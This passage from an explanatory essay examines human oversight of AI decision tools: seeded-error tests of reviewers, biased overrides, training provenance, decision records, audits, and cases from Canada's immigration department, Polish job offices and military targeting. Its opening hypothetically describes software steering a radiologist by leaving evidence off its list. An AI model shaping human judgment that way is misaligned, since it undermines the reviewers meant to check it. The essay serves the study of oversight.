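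Withholding the answer deprives people of useful advice when the software weighs the evidence better than they do. It also doesn't guarantee that the software presents the evidence neutrally. A system that left the density of the shadow off the list could steer the radiologist as effectively as a low score, and she would have no recommendation to question.

### Seeded errors

A hospital can place known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among the real ones to test whether its reviewers still catch mistakes. Airports have long tested security screeners this way. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener stops the bag, a message tells her that the threat was artificial. She also gets a message if she lets the bag through, and the software records the miss.

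Airports need artificial threats because real ones are so rare that a screener could lose the ability to spot them without anyone noticing. People searching images also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so frequent artificial threats may keep screeners alert. The records are good evidence of how often screeners detect the inserted images, but weaker evidence of how well they would detect real weapons. A carefully hidden weapon may be harder to see than anything in the software's library, and nobody knows how many real weapons have got through.

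Small tests give imprecise estimates of an individual's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, her estimated rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 81%. A reviewer with a long-run rate of 36% would catch 12 or more about once in 40 tests, and one with a rate of 81% would catch 12 or fewer about as often. Disciplining her for scoring 12 when a colleague scored 15 would therefore be unfair.

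The hospital would need around 370 seeded errors to estimate her rate to within about 5 percentage points. If it seeded one case in every 100 and she read 10,000 cases a year, this would take almost four years, by which time her ability might have changed. The hospital could estimate a department's combined rate more quickly. If 20 reviewers each received 20 seeded errors and together caught 240 of the 400, the interval would be about 55% to 65%.

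The same figures give a rough estimate of how many real errors a reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer who caught 12 of 20 seeded errors also caught 30 real ones. At a detection rate of 60%, there were probably about 50 real errors, so she missed about 20. At the ends of the interval, the number missed could be as low as 7 or as high as 53. The estimate also assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

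The choice of errors is therefore crucial. If one of the 20 seeded errors was a faint shadow behind the collarbone, the radiologist could miss it and still score 95%. The hospital also has to count how often reviewers overrule correct outputs, since someone who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

Seeding must not endanger patients. Old scans with confirmed diagnoses are safer than false scores on current patients' scans, but they take up reviewers' time. Too many seeded errors could also cause algorithm aversion. Barot cites research in which people who saw an algorithm make mistakes turned to human forecasts, even though these were worse. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors the hospital planted should limit this aversion.

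### When the person's own judgment is the problem

A reviewer who is free to disagree with the software may do so out of prejudice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had done.

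Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told them which AI the grades came from.

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias remained |

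Human oversight did not stop the generic AI from turning a preference for women into one for men, and it did not preserve the fair AI's neutrality on nationality. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they often ignored both, although most would have earned more by following either.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. However, those preferences affected choices about as strongly without AI, so the AI did not make people more prejudiced in this respect. The choices were artificial, and the experiment left out the legal and social pressures that real employers face. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule AI.

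Recording a first judgment would have preserved these preferences, and asking for reasons might only have led people to justify them better. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the pattern of people's decisions, including when they override the software, because a bias may be noticeable only across many decisions.

Influence through training is harder to guard against, because it can make a first judgment wrong before any of these designs takes effect. Vicente and Matute found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making some of its errors when they later judged without it. If the radiologist had been required to record her opinion before seeing the assistant's score, she would probably have entered "normal", and the score would then have confirmed her answer.

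## Designs for training, records and independent review

Changing what the assistant shows the radiologist cannot correct what she learned on the teaching platform. Her teachers and the hospital would have to change what trainees learn from, keep evidence of what influenced them, and have people with different training check their work, none of which she could arrange herself.

### Teaching cases with a known history

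A teaching platform could keep a short history of every case: where the scan came from, who labelled it, whether that person saw a later diagnosis or only the image, and whether AI suggested the label or wrote the case. It could also record which trainees saw the case and how their answers were marked. If the labels on faint shadows later proved wrong, the hospital could trace everyone who had learned from them.

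Recording this history needs no new technology. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes PROV-DM, an existing web standard for recording who did what to a piece of data, though it is poor at recording why. Getting someone to act on the history is harder. The platform in the invented case could have truthfully listed thousands of labels as "from image only", and a busy teacher might not have seen a problem. A firm rule would work better, such as allowing the platform to deduct points only where surgery or follow-up has confirmed the diagnosis.

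The hospital also needs a reserve of test cases that AI did not help select or label, and that nobody uses for teaching or model training. Doctors order biopsies only when someone suspects a tumour, so biopsied cases leave out the tumours that everyone missed. To include those, the hospital has to find patients who were later diagnosed with cancer and use their earlier X-rays. It also has to replace cases that staff begin to recognise.

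Even a small reserve of cases can reveal a large blind spot. If it contains five tumours behind the collarbone, a radiologist who misses 60% of such tumours has a 91% chance of missing at least two, while one who misses 10% has an 8% chance. But someone has to think of including these tumours, so the reserve should cover the kinds of cases the software often gets wrong as well as those trainees usually find difficult.

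Buying the teaching platform and the reading assistant from separate companies might also help. It would achieve little if both companies bought scans from the same data supplier, and models from different companies can still make similar mistakes, as Spiro found with forecasting questions. The contract should therefore require separately made labels. A hospital that can afford only one supplier could still teach partly from its own confirmed cases.

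All of these are proposals. No experiment appears to have tested whether case histories, AI-free reserves or separate suppliers produce reviewers who catch more of a system's errors.

### Regular practice without AI

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for longer, because autopilots leave pilots with little practice at flying by hand. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, lists six manual exercises that the agency had recently added to required airline training. They include recovering from a stall and flying without a reliable airspeed reading, which the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to do. The alert recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions permit. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

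European practice is less uniform. According to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), some airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA's advice on manual flying is not mandatory, and it is more cautious than the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) about extensive manual flying with passengers on board. EASA also asks airlines to monitor flight data for any loss of precision.

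Aviation is therefore a good precedent for compulsory unaided exercises in a simulator, and a weaker one for unaided work on real cases. Neither aviation nor the colonoscopy studies show how much practice is enough, although the Polish study suggests that a little may not prevent deskilling. Thinking skills may need the most attention. An advisory group's report for the FAA cites a NASA study which concluded that skills such as navigation and recognising failures erode quickly without practice.

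A pilot who flies badly by hand can see that the aircraft is off course, whereas a radiologist who misreads a scan without AI may not find out for years. Practice without AI on ordinary scans could therefore just reinforce her mistakes. She needs cases with confirmed diagnoses and prompt feedback, and the hospital needs to keep separate cases for testing her.

It should repeat those tests. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which systems that gave direct answers made people rely on them more over time, and people then missed even obvious errors. A test on the first day would not have predicted this. Some evidence also supports showing people a system's failures during training, which the EDPS says can reduce automation bias.

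### A record that shows influence

An ordinary software log would not be enough to explain the missed cancer. Solozobov examined more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that combined the model's output, the rules applied to it, the other systems involved and what people did with the result. He proposes a format that combines all four, including a record of human overrides. But a log that starts when the radiologist opens the X-ray would still omit her three years on the teaching platform.

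The table shows what a fuller record might contain in her case.

| Entry | What the investigator finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment, saved before the score appears | "Normal" | The score did not change her mind |
| Advice shown | Low cancer score | The assistant missed the tumour too |
| Model version | A version built on the data supplier's labels | It shared its labels with the teaching platform |
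| Time spent | 50 seconds, about her usual time | She did not rush this X-ray more than others |
| Final decision | "Normal" | She kept to her first judgment |
| Reason | "Shadow looks like overlapping bone" | She saw the shadow and misread it |
| Training history | Points deducted for 140 faint shadows | The platform had taught her to pass them |

If her first judgment had been "suspicious" and she had changed it after seeing the score, the record would be evidence of influence through advice. Here it is evidence of influence through training, but not proof, because she could have made an ordinary mistake or picked up the habit from the assistant during two years of work.

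Routine test results could help the investigator find the source of the error. If the radiologist had missed four of five tumours behind the collarbone, and colleagues who used the same assistant but had trained elsewhere had missed one, the training platform would be the likely source. If those colleagues had also missed four, the investigator would suspect the assistant, or might find that such tumours are hard for everyone to spot. The tests have to predate the complaint, because a radiologist who has just learned that she missed such a tumour will check that area more carefully than she did before.

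The tribunal could then use the record to trace the platform to its labels, and the labels to the developer and the data supplier. It would still have to decide what each of them owed the patient.

Reasons are most useful if the record shows what they changed. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes a demonstration record in which a reviewer changes the software's diagnosis of a mechanical fault. The software first scores a broken sensor (0.91) above a broken linkage (0.84). The reviewer rejects one piece of evidence and adds new evidence that replacing the sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's score then falls to −1.02, and the reviewer approves "linkage failure".

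Solozobov suggests saving storage by keeping brief data on every decision, more on those that cross a threshold, and full evidence only where the stakes are high. This is sensible for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second, but an X-ray with a low score and a reviewer who agreed would cross few thresholds, so little would be saved about it. The hospital should save all the entries in the table for every X-ray, which would take only a few lines of text. The training history also has to be kept for the trainee's whole career. Trainees should have their own copies, since the company that ran the training platform may no longer exist when they need them.

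### How records can harm staff

A record this detailed is also a means of surveillance. A manager could use the timings to pressure slow readers, who may be the careful ones. Staff who expect a lawyer to read every entry may order unnecessary scans or agree with the machine because that looks safer.

The form used to record decisions can encourage reviewers to agree with the AI. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), mentions existing rules that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. If agreeing takes one click, such rules make disagreeing more work. A hospital could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of decisions, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the AI.

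Records can also shift blame downwards, because they usually describe what front-line staff did and leave out what managers decided. Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. The software's vendors blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had more say than the detective over whether the police used it.

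The hospital's record should therefore include who chose the software, who set the length of the worklist, what the audits found and who read them. Managers should see only department totals, and entries about named individuals should be opened only to investigate a particular harm or to give someone feedback. These limits work only if staff believe managers will respect them. The radiologist would still have good reason to want the record, since her training history is the best evidence in her defence.

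### Authority, time and outside checks

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff who were supposed to review automated welfare debts had targets that rewarded issuing more notices. In both cases, staff formally had the authority to disagree, but their managers made it difficult to use.

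Reviewers have real authority only if their organisation lets them override the system without a manager's permission and ignores how often they agree with it when deciding appraisals and bonuses.

Reviewers also need time. A reviewer with 500 cases to check in eight hours has less than 58 seconds for each, even without a break. If a proper check takes four minutes, she can do 120. The organisation then needs more than four times as many reviewers or far fewer cases, or it must admit that nobody properly reviewed the other 380. AI can make this worse by producing work faster than people can check it. Victoria University of Wellington's *Like drinking from a firehose* (2026) gives the example of a 50-page report that takes 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to review.

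Audits have to include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software. Suppose a radiologist overrides the assistant on 500 of 10,000 X-rays, and 20 of the 9,500 on which they agree contain a missed tumour. An audit of every override would find none of the 20. A random sample of 300 agreements would have only a 47% chance of including at least one, and an auditor who had learned from the same labels might also miss the tumour. Matching all 9,500 with later cancer diagnoses would eventually find most of the missed tumours, which would be too late for some of these patients but could help protect future ones.

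The EDPS warns that such sampling happens after the decision and does not help people whose cases nobody selects. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure. This would have missed the radiologist's X-ray if the assistant was confident, so some of the sample should always be random.

Adding a second overseer can make it unclear who is responsible. When Gaube and colleagues tested a template for documenting oversight on a hiring system, they found that neither of its two overseers might end up responsible. Writing down who decides what, and when, is an easy way to discover this problem early.

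Someone outside the organisation should check how much reviewers depend on the system. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure is worrying, but it doesn't prove that officers deferred to the system, so an auditor also needs the judgments they made before seeing the recommendation, or cases in which they never saw it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a proposal to rotate auditors or limit their terms so that they don't come to share the interests of the organisation they inspect.

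### Canada's immigration department

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) publishes unusually detailed accounts of its safeguards. Its tools approve the eligibility part of routine applications and sort the rest for officers. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) states that no tool can refuse an application or recommend refusal. An officer might still become suspicious of applicants the tool did not approve, so IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of automated approval as a reason to refuse. IRCC also uses AI to find patterns of fraud, but does not send that tool's output directly to the officers who decide individual cases.

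In 2023, data scientists from another department reviewed a tool for one type of work permit. They had no serious concerns about the tool, but warned that officers might be less strict with applicants whose eligibility it had approved. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes two responses. Staff fully assess a random sample of applications twice a week, and the user manual leaves out the tool's rules so that officers aren't swayed by them. However, officers who don't know the rules can't easily notice a bad one.

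People wrote the rules for that tool without AI. Some of the department's other rules come from machine learning on past applications, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, so they could repeat past officers' mistakes. Staff review these rules before use and compare the results with those of full human reviews. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that the department sends officers a share of the applications its visa system would have approved, for full review. This is close to an AI-free reserve, but it compares the system with officers' opinions, not with confirmed facts.

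The department sometimes expects too much of such checks. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), on two other work-permit tools, claims that monitoring whether officers approve the same applications as the tools ensures that the tools have not introduced bias. Agreement can't ensure that, since officers may share the bias or have learned it from the tools. The check would be stronger if officers did not know the tool's decision and if IRCC published how often they disagreed with it.

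Canada's Auditor General has also examined a tool for sorting spousal applications. According to openparliament.ca (2023), her office told a parliamentary committee that IRCC had met the requirements for managing the tool's quality, but that only applicants who met the tool's criteria got faster decisions. IRCC's *Processing Applications for Permanent Resident* (2023) records that the audit also found the department had not monitored whether the tool cut overall processing times. By then the department had finalised more than 63,500 applications sorted by the tool. The outside audit was useful because it examined who benefited, which quality checks on individual decisions would not have shown.

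### Recommendations for military units

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have proposed safeguards for military decision support. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, and a parallel report from CSET make five recommendations:

- Commanders should set out when, where and in what circumstances a unit may use a system, and withdraw it if conditions change.
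- Operators should study and practise with it, and those involved in lethal decisions should pass an examination.
- Leaders should repeatedly certify that the unit as a whole can use it properly, with the help of logs and outside analysts.
- Each unit should have an officer responsible for AI safety.
- Units should document errors and harms, and armed forces should consider publishing some of the reports.

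There is a strong case for repeated certification, because oversight can disappear without any change to the software. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israel used its Lavender and Gospel targeting systems with extensive oversight before October 2023, but that policy then changed and staff stopped reviewing each result. A certificate issued the year before would no longer have reflected how the systems were used.

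Probasco and colleagues base their recommendations on existing military safety programmes but did not test the recommendations themselves. Their main example of operator qualification is an early programme at the US geospatial intelligence agency. They also don't discuss a weakness in the examination. If the scenarios come from the generator that the officers trained on, a unit that has learned the generator's patterns will pass easily. Examiners should include scenarios that people have written independently, preferably based on real events.

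### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green would go further and make government agencies show that human oversight works before they rely on it. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that none required agencies to test how people worked with an algorithm before deploying it. He argues that these policies let agencies promote an algorithm's benefits, then play down its role when criticized. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion" that a person would review.

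He proposes two stages. First, the agency would publish a report justifying the use of the algorithm at all. The more a decision depends on discretion, or the less trustworthy the algorithm is, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. If people are to oversee it, the agency would need experimental evidence that they can, first from laypeople in a laboratory and then from practitioners. It would also need a plan to keep monitoring the overseers afterwards. Second, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule that city departments may use surveillance technology only after a public meeting and the city council's approval.

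If managers introduce a flawed system without evidence that staff can oversee it, Green thinks they should not be allowed to blame staff for failing to do so. Staff would still be accountable for what could reasonably be expected of them.

One objection is that people would wait longer for useful systems. IRCC found that its visa system made eligibility checks on simple applications 87% faster. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so a programme that screened 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers for each year it delayed using AI. Some of those cancers, though not all, would have caused harm.

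The delay need not do so much harm, though. The Swedish trial itself tested people working with AI, and half of the women in it had AI-supported screening while it ran. An agency can likewise introduce a system for a randomly chosen part of its work and collect evidence there. Green's proposal applies only to high-stakes uses, and a tool that can only approve routine applications probably needs a lighter test than one that helps decide who goes to prison.

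A more serious difficulty is that tests before adoption will mostly miss AI's influence through training, which may take years to appear. Waiting that long would be unreasonable, so approval could instead expire after a few years. To renew it, the agency would have to show that its reviewers still catch errors on cases verified without AI. If they don't, the agency might still be able to justify the system, but only by showing that it is safe enough with nobody checking it.
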